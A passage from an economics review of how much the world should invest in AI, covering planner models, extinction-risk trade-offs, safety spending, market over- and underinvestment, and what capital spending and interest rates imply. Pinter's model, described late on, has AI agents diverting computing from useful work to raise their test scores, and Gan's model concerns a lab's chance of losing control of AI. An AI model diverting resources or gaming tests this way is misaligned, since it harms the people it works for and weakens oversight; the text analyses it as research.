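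Waiting is better because it saves $10 trillion half the time and delays the benefits by only a year. It remains better unless the chance of success is above 91 percent. If the evidence takes ten years to arrive, waiting is better only when the chance of success is below 56 percent.

Waiting is better because the planner can't get the money back. If the planner could recover $9.5 trillion of the $10 trillion after a stall, starting now would be just as good as waiting. Much less could be recovered from computing hardware, since GATE assumes that 30 percent of it is lost each year.

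But the evidence may not appear without investment, because developers learn what a much larger training run can do mainly by carrying one out. Suppose that the first $2 trillion of the program shows within a year whether the other $8 trillion will pay off. Starting with the $2 trillion then has an expected value of −2 + 0.5 × (30 − 8)/1.05 = $8.5 trillion. This approach breaks even when the chance of success is about one in ten, whereas committing all $10 trillion at those odds would lose $7 trillion on average.

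Learning can therefore favor early spending on research and large experimental training runs, which produce information. It doesn't favor building a huge stock of chips early to run AI that doesn't exist yet, because that produces very little information.

### Trading growth against extinction

GATE's planner faces no risk of catastrophe. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should use an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. Using it for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate. The chance of surviving is e^(−hT), where h is the yearly risk of extinction. The planner maximizes

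e^(−hT) × u(c),

where u(c) is the yearly welfare of someone who consumes c, and being dead counts as zero. The best stopping point follows from comparing the cost and benefit of one more year:

1. Another year of AI use destroys a share h of expected welfare, which costs h × u(c).
2. It also raises consumption by a share g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of an extra dollar.
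3. The two are equal when u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/h.

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. He puts it at about 6 for the United States today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000. In his model, society should use the AI until people are rich enough for this value to reach the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 if growth is 10 percent and the risk is 1 percent.

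How long it takes for the value of a year of life to reach 10 depends on η. Let m be consumption as a multiple of today's. If η is 1 (logarithmic utility), a year of life is worth 6 + ln m, which reaches 10 when m is e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years at 10 percent growth, and the cumulative risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. If η is 2, a year of life is worth 7m − 1, which reaches 10 when m is 1.57. That takes 4.5 years, with a cumulative risk of 4 percent. Both results match the paper's. GATE's η of 1.45 gives about 9 years and a risk of 8 percent.

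These results are sensitive to the assumed risk and growth. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, g/h falls to 5, which is below 6, so society should never start. The same is true if the risk is 1 percent but AI brings growth of only 5 percent, the top of Moll and Imas's baseline range. Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up". The model also has all the growth and risk happen at once, so the 40 years measure how intensively society uses AI, not calendar time.

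In Jones's second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. In return, growth rises from 2 to 10 percent a year, or consumption immediately becomes infinite. AI may also cut the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth taking.

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
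|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With η at 2, even infinite consumption would raise the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7 in today's terms, which would justify a risk of at most one in seven. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year halves this maximum risk to 7.1 percent, because people would have become much richer without AI.

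Longer lives don't lose value in this way. In Jones's model, the planner discounts future welfare by 1 percent a year because it comes later and by another 1 percent for the chance of dying. Halving the death rate lowers the total from 2 to 1.5 percent. This makes the future worth a third more, which is enough by itself for the planner to accept a 25 percent risk of extinction.

Many people would reject that conclusion. As Jones points out, a 10 percent chance of human extinction is no worse in the model than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. A 2024 extension of the paper, *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, adds pauses. Its author found an error in the code in 2025, and in the corrected version pausing is best in some cases.

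### How catastrophe risk changes the best investment share

With the same values, suppose that full automation carries a 10 percent risk of extinction whenever it comes. Bringing it forward by a year then has a 90 percent chance of adding $50 trillion of output and a 10 percent chance of depriving everyone of a year of ordinary life.

If a year of life is worth six times yearly consumption, a year of life for the whole world is worth about $560 trillion. At a 10 percent risk, the expected loss is $56 trillion and the expected gain is $45 trillion, so a faster arrival isn't worth having even if it costs nothing. The expected loss and gain are equal at a risk of about 8 percent.

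Automating sooner could also raise the total risk by leaving less time for safety research. Jones values the rest of an average American's life at 180 times yearly consumption. Applied to the whole world, that ratio would give a value of about $17,000 trillion. If automating a year sooner adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction, the expected loss is about $17 trillion, a third of the $50 trillion gain. An increase of 0.3 points would cancel the gain.

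Applying the American value of life to the whole world probably overstates these losses. In Jones's formula, poorer people value a year of life at a smaller multiple of their consumption, so they would accept more risk for the same percentage gain. Still, if more AI spending raises the risk, the best share of output to invest is lower than in a model without that risk, and can be zero.

Medical progress has the opposite effect. If AI halved a death rate of 1 percent, getting that AI a year sooner would save 0.5 percent of the population. By the same valuation, those lives are worth about $84 trillion, more than the gain in output. This figure is too high because most people who die are old and have fewer years left than the average person. Even so, a planner who expects AI to lengthen lives has a strong reason to invest more.

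### Spending to make AI safer

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks how much of US GDP should go to making it safer. One benchmark is the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Another is that US agencies value a life at about $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1 percent risk of death worth $100,000 per person. Annual GDP per person is about $85,000.

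Jones's baseline is a 1 percent risk of extinction over the next ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of US GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives optimal shares from 5.9 to 29.5 percent. The highest share comes from also counting the welfare of one future generation the same size as the present one.

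Jones also tries 10 million random combinations of assumptions. The average share is 8.1 percent of GDP, although a third of the combinations give zero. The average rises to 18.4 percent with the future generation included and to 20.7 percent if the risk can be as high as 10 percent.

These shares look much too high for the risks Jones assumes. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 per person and lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, a reduction worth only $25,000 per person. The March 2025 draft seems to count the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one year.

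With all ten years of cost included, the same formula gives optimal spending of zero at a 1 percent risk, 8.3 percent of GDP at a 5 percent risk, and 15.8 percent at a 10 percent risk. Counting one future generation justifies spending about 5 percent of GDP even at a 1 percent risk. Most of the random combinations in Jones's main simulation would give zero spending. The abstract of the published chapter still recommends at least 1 percent in most cases.

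Large safety budgets could still be right. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Under the formula, the first dollar is also hardly more effective than the average one, whereas a society that has spent little on a problem can often find cheap ways to reduce it. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes on ordinary cost-benefit grounds, even without giving special weight to distant generations.

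AI safety research is also software research, so it counts toward the AI investment share. A higher risk of catastrophe can therefore lower spending on more capable AI while raising spending on safer AI.

### Adopting AI slowly while learning about its harms

Many possible harms fall short of extinction but would be hard to undo. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Their example has these features:

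- There is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average.
- When it arrives, half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back.
- The yearly damage in a sector is one to five times what the sector produces.

The chance that a disaster is still to come falls from 20 percent to 8 percent after 20 years without one, and to 3 percent after 40 years. The planner therefore starts with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and adds others later.

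Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent. By the paper's formula, a sector where the damage would be three times output should wait about 35 years to adopt the technology in the first case and 48 in the second.

A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage it could do grows along with its abilities. Faster growth also makes the distant future matter more compared with the next few years, so a delay matters relatively less. When the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead favors faster adoption.

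The example depends heavily on its discount rate of 4 percent. At that rate, damage that never ends has a present value of 500 times its first year's amount if it grows by 3.8 percent a year, compared with 71 times if it grows by 2.6 percent. The model doesn't work when growth exceeds the discount rate, so it can't be applied to an economy that grows by 20 percent a year, like the one in GATE.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the harms at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. They acknowledge that early adoption might teach people how to use it safely. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) notes that the economist Joshua Gans finds that learning from adoption itself generally favors faster adoption. The same distinction applied to the $10 trillion program, where waiting was worthwhile only if the evidence would arrive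 anyway.

As before, slower adoption mostly delays purchases of chips for running AI. Private firms would adopt AI faster than the planner would, because they ignore some of the harm to others. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same for two companies racing to deploy advanced AI.

### Whether faster growth could be safer

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that slowing technology can make a catastrophe more likely. The world already has dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, and if the yearly risk stayed at its present level forever, a catastrophe would eventually be certain. Long-term survival therefore requires reaching a state in which the risk keeps falling toward zero.

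If the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on which technologies exist, faster progress lowers the total risk by shortening each dangerous stage. A stage with a yearly risk of 0.1 percent carries a total risk of about 5 percent if it lasts 50 years, and about half that if it lasts 25.

Growth also increases spending on safety, because as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they value their future more. In the model, the yearly risk first rises with technology and later falls as the planner spends more on safety. It falls fast enough for long-term survival only if η is above 1.

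In one simulation, with η at 1.5, the yearly risk is now about 0.1 percent and peaks in about 25 years. The chance of long-term survival is 65 percent, and jumping ahead by ten years of technological progress raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. In a 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and could easily be high.

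The argument is weaker when the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. Doubling the pace of progress then halves the time spent developing them but raises the yearly risk. Total risk stays the same if the yearly risk doubles, as in Jones's first model, and rises by half if it triples. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of speed is ambiguous in this case, and that governments might respond to danger much less sensibly than the planner in their model does.

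Most other objections are to an earlier version that Aschenbrenner wrote alone. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the model ties risk to consumption, whereas the worst dangers plausibly come from new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids this criticism because technology directly causes the risk in it. A forum post, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, suggests that the argument may fail if advanced AI makes the peak risk high enough. It also suggests spending a larger share on safety without changing growth.

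The main problem with applying the argument to AI investment is that it covers a speedup of all technology together, while raising the AI investment share speeds up AI much more than vaccines, law or arms control. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, protective measures improve at a fixed pace while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of survival falls to zero. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that if transformative AI may be close, a few years of developing protective technologies first could be quite valuable.

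Gan models this kind of choice within a single AI lab. The lab divides its computing among serving customers, making AI more capable, and safety research, and its total computing grows at the same pace whatever it chooses. Based on the AI Futures Project's judgment, Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI over 18 months if the lab does no extra safety work. Moving computing from customers to safety research lowers that chance to 51 percent, but customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of their services over the same period. If the chance starts at 25 percent, the same policy lowers it to 14 percent.

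The best time for this safety research is early, because what the lab learns protects every later model. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a more cautious plan, in which the lab does safety research first and then resumes development. This plan gives up 13 percent of five years of services and lowers the risk from 75 percent to 8 percent, but only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how productive it is. In both papers the lab uses as much computing as before, so the world could reduce the danger without lowering the share of output it invests in AI.

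## When private investment falls short of the best level or exceeds it

In GATE and DICE-AI, a planner sets the AI investment share, but in reality companies decide most AI investment. They may invest less or more than a planner would, depending on how their decisions affect everyone else.

### When a market matches the planner

A competitive market produces the level of investment a planner would choose only under strict conditions. No buyer or seller can be large enough to move prices. People must be able to trade everything they care about, including future goods and insurance against bad outcomes. Each party's decisions must affect others only through prices.

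Buying chips to serve customers comes fairly close to this ideal. Companies aren't necessarily buying too few chips, even if users gain far more from computing than they pay. Suppose the most valuable chip does work worth $100,000 a year to its users, the least valuable does work worth $10,000, and competition sets the rent for each at $10,000. Users of the most valuable chip gain $90,000 a year more than they pay, but a planner still wouldn't add another chip that costs $10,000 a year and does work worth slightly less than that.

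Research is different because once someone finds a better algorithm, everyone can use it at no extra cost. Charging for it keeps some people from using it, but giving it away leaves the inventor with no way to pay for the work. In a review of GATE for Epoch AI, Ben Golub notes that without such spillovers, and with complete enough markets, the market would reach the same solution as the planner. A good enough market for intellectual property could in principle close the gap that spillovers create.

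AI research also involves few companies, and some of its effects are harmful. Epoch AI says in *GATE* that it used a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about market structure, but that the model therefore leaves out market power and strategic decisions about when to release new AI capabilities. The model also doesn't produce wages, interest rates or other prices, which makes it harder to check against real markets.

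Golub recommends extending the model with taxes and subsidies that push private investment away from the planner's level, and considers this the easiest extension. GATE's research wedge covers only benefits that companies fail to capture, and it has little effect. Golub would also include harms that AI companies don't pay for, such as loss of control over weapons, biological hazards and political instability. Golub argues that it is then no longer obvious that the world does too little AI research, and that slowing it down might be better for society.

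### Why companies may invest too little

Suppose a research budget R produces benefits worth V × R^λ, and the company that pays for it keeps a share k of them. The company spends until the last dollar brings back exactly one dollar, which gives

R = (k × λ × V)^(1/(1−λ)).

A planner counts all the benefits, so the planner's k is 1 and private spending is k^(1/(1−λ)) times the planner's. The table shows this ratio for GATE's λ of 0.14 and for a λ of 0.5, at which returns diminish more slowly.

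| Share of benefits the company keeps | Private research spending as a share of the planner's, λ = 0.14 | Same, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 25% |
| 25% | 20% | 6% |
| 10% | 7% | 1% |

The shortfall is larger when returns diminish slowly, because a company that kept all the benefits would then have reason to spend much more.

Some of the benefits of a company's AI research go to users and to competitors, who learn from published papers, from employees they hire away and from the finished models. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. From early 2024 to October 2026, the price of a given level of ability on OpenRouter fell by 71 percent a year. Companies rarely cut the prices of existing models. The fall came from new models that offered more for the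 money, so much of the benefit of the research behind them went to buyers.

The best-known estimate of the shortfall covers all research. Earlier studies had put society's yearly return on research at 30 percent or more, well above what ordinary investments earn. Jones and Williams (1998), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, show that these figures are a lower limit and conclude that the best level of research spending is at least two to four times the actual level. Jones and Summers find that innovation brings society many times what it costs, even on conservative assumptions. However, they measure the average return, and the next dollar spent may earn much less.

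These findings apply only partly to AI, because they concern research, and much AI spending pays for machines that serve customers. Inference Magazine roughly estimated that AI labs use 40 percent of their computing for training and experiments. If the same split applied to the 0.75 percent of world output that the nine largest cloud companies are investing, quadrupling the research part would raise the total to about 1.7 percent, compared with 3 percent if all of the investment quadrupled.

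The true multiple for AI could be higher, since AI may speed up research in other fields and AI companies can't collect the benefits. It could also be lower, because the older estimates come from technologies that mostly carried no risk of catastrophe. Those estimates also combine the effects of copying, rivalry and duplicated work in a single number, so they can't show what happens in an industry where rivalry is unusually strong.

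### Why companies may invest too much

Suppose an AI system will earn $100 billion for whichever company finishes it first and nothing for anyone else. A single company could spend $40 billion and be sure of building it. A competitor with an equal chance of winning would also spend $40 billion, because its average payoff would be $50 billion. For society, the competitor's program is worth only the time it saves or the improvement it forces. If that comes to $15 billion, the competitor's bet is profitable on average but wastes $25 billion of society's resources. Golub also mentions this possibility, since the hope of a monopoly works like a subsidy for research in markets where the winner takes nearly everything.

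Even when there is no single prize to win, part of what a company earns from a better model comes from customers who leave its competitors. Zhang and Zhang find that a typical leading model on OpenRouter loses half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its initial growth and 96 percent within a year. Newer models from competitors take about four-fifths of what it loses. The company's own newer models take between a tenth and a third, depending on how close a replacement buyers consider them.

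When a competitor releases a newer AI model, the old one still works as well as it did when it was released, so society has lost nothing. But the old model's owner has lost most of its market position and has to release another model to win it back. Zhang and Zhang estimate that at least three-quarters of each year's spending on new versions only replaces what competitors have made obsolete.

That figure overstates how quickly a company's investment loses its value, for two reasons. Much of what a company learns carries over to its next model, and Zhang and Zhang estimate that its lead in ability over other developers shrinks by only 40 to 50 percent a year. OpenRouter was also growing so fast that the typical leading model still on sale after a year earned nearly as much then as it had near the beginning, although its share had collapsed. Rapid obsolescence also doesn't prove that companies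 invest too much, because users benefit from each better model that displaces an old one.

### Comparing rivals' losses with users' gains

Zhang and Zhang's model compares the two effects directly. A company invests more than a planner would exactly when the profit that an improvement takes from rivals is larger than the gain to users that the company fails to capture. The ratio of the rivals' loss to the users' gain is

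price sensitivity × profit margin × rivals' share of the market.

Price sensitivity is the percentage by which a model's market share falls when its price rises by 1 percent, if that share is small.

Suppose, to match the market in early 2026, that three companies each have 27 percent of it, and that free services, openly available models and small suppliers have the other 19 percent. One company makes an improvement to its AI model that is worth $1 million a year to its existing users. Of the customers who switch to it, 74 percent come from the two rivals and 26 percent come from the other suppliers, which are assumed to make no profit. If all three companies set their prices to maximize profit, the rivals lose $740,000 a year. The ratio of the rivals' loss to the existing users' gain is therefore 0.74, and the company ignores a net benefit to others of $260,000 a year.

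By this calculation, companies invest too little, but not by much. The planner values a small improvement 17 percent more than the company does. With GATE's returns to research, that would justify spending only about 20 percent more.

The result assumes that the companies are alike, have the same profit margins and take each other's investment plans as given. It also depends more on the model's form than on the data. If demand follows the standard formula that Zhang and Zhang use and companies set prices to maximize profit, the ratio is below 1 whenever some customers use free or open alternatives. With separate estimates of price sensitivity and with margins of 40 to 80 percent, they get ratios from 0.15 to 0.89. None of those estimates comes from a pricing experiment, and the companies with closed models don't reveal their margins.

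The ratio also changes with the market. It rose from 0.64 to 0.79 after May 2025, as free and open alternatives lost customers. Meanwhile, the best open models have come closer to the best closed ones, and that change alone would lower the ratio to 0.51. Strong open models make companies more likely to invest too little by the planner's standard, because an improvement then takes less profit from rivals for each dollar users gain.

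Zhang and Zhang test whether racing reverses the result, since small leads matter a great deal in this market. In their model, a company that moves slightly ahead of two equal rivals raises its market share from 27 to 46 percent, and one that falls behind by the same amount drops to 14 percent. They simulate two companies that decide each month whether to pay for a new release. In one version, where a release costs 0.6 percent of annual revenue, each company releases four models a year, while the planner would have it release six. A cartel would release fewer than the competing companies do. When a release costs between 1 and 3 percent of revenue, each company keeps changing its plan in response to the other, so the simulation produces no result.

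The planner in this model counts company profits, the gains of the software developers who buy access, and the cost of computing. The case for more investment would be stronger if the planner also counted knowledge that rivals copy, and weaker if the planner counted harm to people outside the market.

### When less AI capacity would be better

Pinter studies one such harm. As described earlier, AI agents in this model divert some computing capacity from useful work, which raises the risk of a common loss, shared by everyone. They do so because they care about their test scores as well as the company's profit. The probability of the loss is

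1 − e^(−ξX),

where X is the total capacity diverted and ξ measures how dangerous diversion is.

A company deciding how much capacity to install takes wages and the overall risk as given. When all companies expand together, both change:

1. Companies compete for the same workers, so wages rise. Useful work becomes less profitable, and agents divert more capacity.
2. The extra diversion makes a common loss more likely. Companies can expect to keep less of their profit, but the loss doesn't reduce the agents' scores, so agents divert still more.
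3. Every household faces the higher risk, whichever company's agents caused it.

For these reasons, the market installs too much capacity, and a small coordinated cut raises human welfare. In Pinter's numerical example, the last unit of capacity takes away 0.200 units of household welfare and adds only 0.141. Welfare is highest when capacity is 14 percent below the market level.

The result requires a single-sector economy in which agents already divert some capacity. If owners could prevent all diversion, they would install exactly as much capacity as the planner would. The feedback through risk must also be weak enough that one more unit of diversion, by raising the risk, causes less than one further unit. If the feedback is stronger than that, a small increase in capacity raises welfare instead.

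Adding a second sector can also reverse the conclusion. In another of Pinter's examples, agents in one sector divert 61 percent of their capacity and agents in the other divert 0.25 percent. Expanding the sector with little diversion makes the other sector's product scarcer and raises its price, which draws agents there back to useful work. A small charge on AI capacity therefore raises welfare if it applies only to the sector with heavy diversion, and lowers welfare if it applies only to the other. Applying the same small charge to both sectors still raises welfare, in this example and in all 27 variations that Pinter tried.

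Nobody has measured how much capacity AI agents divert across the economy. Pinter asked four AI models to estimate the main quantities for a hypothetical group of software companies. Their central answers imply that agents divert 1 to 7 percent of capacity, with a 0.1 to 1.3 percent chance of a common loss in a year. With those inputs, the economic model implies that a planner would install about 2 to 13 percent less capacity than the market, a cut just large enough to stop the diversion. These inputs are guesses, and in two of the more pessimistic scenarios from the same survey, the chance of a common loss is about 68 and 83 percent.

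Besides reducing capacity alone, another remedy is for companies to shift some spending from capacity to checks on their agents, such as hidden tests. In the one-sector model, a small shift raises welfare, even in cases where adding checks without cutting capacity would not. Total AI spending could stay about the same, because the gain comes from changing what companies buy.

### How much of the gap these effects explain

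In GATE, the best level of AI investment is 24 percent of world output, 32 times the 0.75 percent that the largest cloud companies are investing. Jones and Williams find a much smaller gap, with the best level of research spending two to four times the actual level, and Zhang and Zhang's result would raise research spending by only about 20 percent. In Pinter's one-sector model, private investment exceeds the best level.

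Larger spillovers could explain more of the shortfall. For copying and users' gains alone to produce a 32-fold gap in research spending, companies would have to keep only 5 percent of the benefits if λ is 0.14, or 18 percent if it is 0.5. That is possible for something as easy to copy as an algorithm. But the owner of a chip can charge for its use, so these spillovers would lower hardware spending only indirectly, because less research makes less hardware worth buying.

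Companies that accepted GATE's assumptions about the technology would therefore probably be spending much more than they do, even if they expected to keep only a modest part of the gains. Market failures can support the claim that the world invests somewhat too little in AI. The claim that it should invest tens of percent of output also requires that GATE's assumptions about the technology be correct, and that companies be either unaware of this or unable to raise the money.

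Even if GATE were right, its 24 percent would be the best level for the world as a whole, not for any one company or government. A company that spent that much would pay the full cost but share the benefits with its customers and rivals. GATE's $25 trillion would be about three-quarters of US GDP in 2026. In the earlier example, reaching full automation in year 9 instead of year 10 was worth $30 trillion to the world. Americans would gain $7.5 trillion if they received a quarter of that, in line with their share of world output. A government that counted only its own citizens' gains would therefore spend less than a world planner, unless it was racing other countries and had the same reasons to overspend as a company in a race.

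A shortfall in research also does not justify subsidizing all AI spending. Funding research that anyone can use makes up for what companies lose to copying, and charging for computing capacity can reduce harms like those in Pinter's model. A general subsidy would also pay companies to take customers from each other, and while chips are scarce, much of the money would go toward higher chip prices.

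## What actual spending and market prices say about expected returns

The models described so far start from what AI might earn and work out how much to invest. Wachter and Wachter instead start from what five large American technology companies spend and work out what AI must earn to justify it. They find that productivity in the AI sector has to rise about 2.7-fold, which is much more than skeptics such as Acemoglu expect but much less than GATE's planner expects. Interest rates also provide evidence of investors' expectations, although economists disagree about how to interpret them.

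### From capital spending to expected productivity

Wachter and Wachter divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in each sector is

Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3),

where K is the sector's capital and z is its productivity, which also includes the work people do. Productivity in the AI sector usually stays constant, but occasionally it jumps in a "rare boom". The other sector has no booms.

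Companies invest until the last dollar breaks even. AI equipment loses 25 percent of its value each year and investors require a 15 percent return, so the last dollar has to earn 40 cents a year. In this formula, its earnings depend only on the ratio of productivity, z, to capital, K. Companies that expect productivity to rise m-fold therefore increase their capital m-fold, and we can infer the productivity growth they expect from the growth of their capital.

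Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle made capital investments of $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter put the total at $755 billion for 2026 and $1,090 billion for 2027, which brings spending over 2024–2027 to $2,452 billion. They get from this sum to m as follows:

1. Spending in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment, so the capital stock was 155/0.25 = $620 billion.
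2. In 2024 the companies replace another $155 billion and expand the stock by 620 × (m − 1).
3. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock, which costs 465 × m in total.
4. Adding these up gives 1,085 × m − 465 = 2,452, so m is about 2.7.

The 15 percent required return doesn't affect the result as long as it stays the same, because it affects the capital companies want before and after the boom equally. Other assumptions matter more, and the next table shows the effect of changing them one at a time.

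| Assumption | Implied rise in AI productivity |
|---|---|
| Wachter and Wachter's main case | 2.7-fold |
| Equipment loses 15% of its value a year instead of 25% | 2.2-fold |
| Spending in 2027 stays at its 2026 level | 2.4-fold |
| Capital grows at the pace of actual spending, not all at once in 2024 | 3.5-fold |
| Half of the 2022 spending had nothing to do with AI, and that half stays constant | 4.4-fold |

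The 2027 figure is an estimate because none of the companies had published a forecast for that year. The 3.5-fold figure comes from adding up actual and projected spending year by year, which gives a capital stock of about $2.2 trillion at the end of 2027. In their slides, Wachter and Wachter give a range of 3.4 to 5.0 for a similar correction.

At 40 cents per dollar, $2.2 trillion of capital has to earn about $860 billion a year after operating costs, some $620 billion more than the 2022 stock had to earn. This increase is about 1 percent of the world's labor income. GATE's planner, by contrast, invests expecting AI to eventually be able to do all the work that labor income pays for.

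But the $620 billion is an average over possible outcomes. Companies would invest the same amount if they saw a one-in-eight chance of earning an extra $5 trillion a year and otherwise expected nothing extra. We can't tell from spending data alone whether companies are investing for a likely moderate gain or an unlikely enormous one.

### From productivity to growth and interest rates

Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030, which gives three scenarios. The last column of the table shows AI investment as a share of the model's total output, which is based on US GDP.

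| Scenario | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterward | AI investment share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (no further boom) | 25% | 5% | 8% | $0.4 trillion | 1.7% |
| Transformative (one more) | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1.2 trillion | 4% |
| Singularity (two more) | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3.2 trillion | 8% |

The GDP figures are cumulative, so the moderate scenario adds less than 1 percentage point a year. Only this scenario follows from the spending data. The other two depend on the 50 percent probabilities, which Wachter and Wachter chose to represent maximum uncertainty. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, also treats the moderate scenario as the most useful for decisions.

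Even in the singularity scenario, AI investment is only about 8 percent of US output. In this model, replacing worn-out AI capital costs about 22 percent of what the AI sector produces, so AI investment's share of output would approach GATE's 24 percent only if AI became nearly the whole economy.

For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter infer the chance of a boom from share prices. In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500 were about 1 percent of share prices. If investors require a real return of 8 percent, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. A 4 percent yearly chance of a 2.7-fold jump gives about that average growth rate.

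This is the weakest step in the paper. It attributes all expected dividend growth to AI, and the 8 percent is also an assumption, which combines a 2.7 percent real return on government bonds with a 5 percent premium for the risk of holding shares. With a premium of 3 percent, the yearly chance of a boom would be a third lower.

Wachter and Wachter also calculate how such booms would affect interest rates. Instead of using a single η, they set risk aversion to 3 and unwillingness to postpone consumption to 1. The safe interest rate rises from 3.6 percent without AI to 3.8 percent in the moderate scenario and 4.2 percent in the singularity scenario. The extra return investors demand on shares rises by less than 0.1 percentage points in the moderate scenario and by 0.6 points in the singularity scenario. The 3-point rise in the paper's abstract applies only once AI is almost the whole economy.

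Separating the two preferences greatly reduces the predicted rise in the safe rate. When AI is almost the whole economy, the rate rises by only 0.5 percentage points. With a value of 3 for both preferences, the rise would be 3.5 points under the same formula, because people who strongly dislike postponing consumption save little when they expect to be richer. If people have the preferences Wachter and Wachter assume, interest rates should therefore reveal little about AI.

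### Whether companies are investing too much or too little

Wachter and Wachter's method shows what companies must believe if they don't expect to lose money. The companies could be wrong, as telecommunications firms were about fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s. Wachter and Wachter write that if the productivity boom doesn't arrive, the buildout will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

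Racing could produce the same result even if every company is right about the technology. Suppose the five companies together plan for 50 percent more business than they get. Their capital then earns 27 cents per dollar instead of 40, and after 25 cents of depreciation, the return is 2 percent instead of 15.

To test for racing, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied rise in productivity is 2.0-fold for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. They take this as a sign that each company's expectations are high even when it is considered separately. But the test can't detect racing, because the 2.7-fold figure is the average of these five numbers, weighted by each company's initial capital. The numbers would be the same if all five companies were overinvesting in the hope of taking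 the same customers.

Market power has the opposite effect. A company that can raise its prices by holding back supply invests less for a given rise in productivity, so the true boom would have to be larger than 2.7-fold to explain the spending.

Adjustment costs also suggest a larger boom. If companies can't get chips, power and buildings as fast as they want, their spending understates their expectations. Wachter and Wachter didn't use the standard formula for these costs because it predicts that investment jumps after a boom and then slows, whereas actual spending has accelerated. The acceleration is also a problem for their account of a single boom before 2024. It fits better with companies becoming more optimistic each year, or with suppliers taking several years to expand.

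Cheap capital may also explain high spending. Ricardo Caballero models this in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), which Andrews and Farboodi summarize in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026). In Caballero's model, an AI boom mostly enriches households that save more of their wealth as they get richer. Their extra saving lowers interest rates, which supports high share prices and more AI investment.

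For example, a project that costs $100 and earns $6 a year forever is worth $75 at an interest rate of 8 percent and $120 at 5 percent. If optimism about AI makes people rich enough to save more, and their saving lowers the rate from 8 to 5 percent, the project becomes worthwhile even though its earnings haven't changed.

A lower required return can explain only part of the spending on equipment that wears out quickly. In Wachter and Wachter's formula, lowering the required return from 15 to 10 percent increases the capital companies want by 22 percent. Lowering it from 15 percent to zero would only double that capital, because the equipment would still lose a quarter of its value each year. Companies that more than triple their AI capital by 2027 must also expect that capital to earn more.

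### What the level of interest rates shows

Long-term interest rates reflect the saving and borrowing of everyone in the market, not just the views of the managers who decide what a few companies invest. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expecting AI to cause either much faster growth or human extinction should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, because people save less if they expect to be much richer or dead. Share prices are harder to interpret, because faster growth may raise them and a risk of extinction lowers them.

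Chow, Halperin and Mazlish based the paper on a forum post in which they noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

Rates have risen since then. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the historical range. He thinks this means markets do not confidently expect 30 percent growth any time soon, but says an expectation of 5 percent growth would be hard to detect. Central banks' fight against inflation probably explains much of the rise, and heavy borrowing by AI companies probably adds to it.

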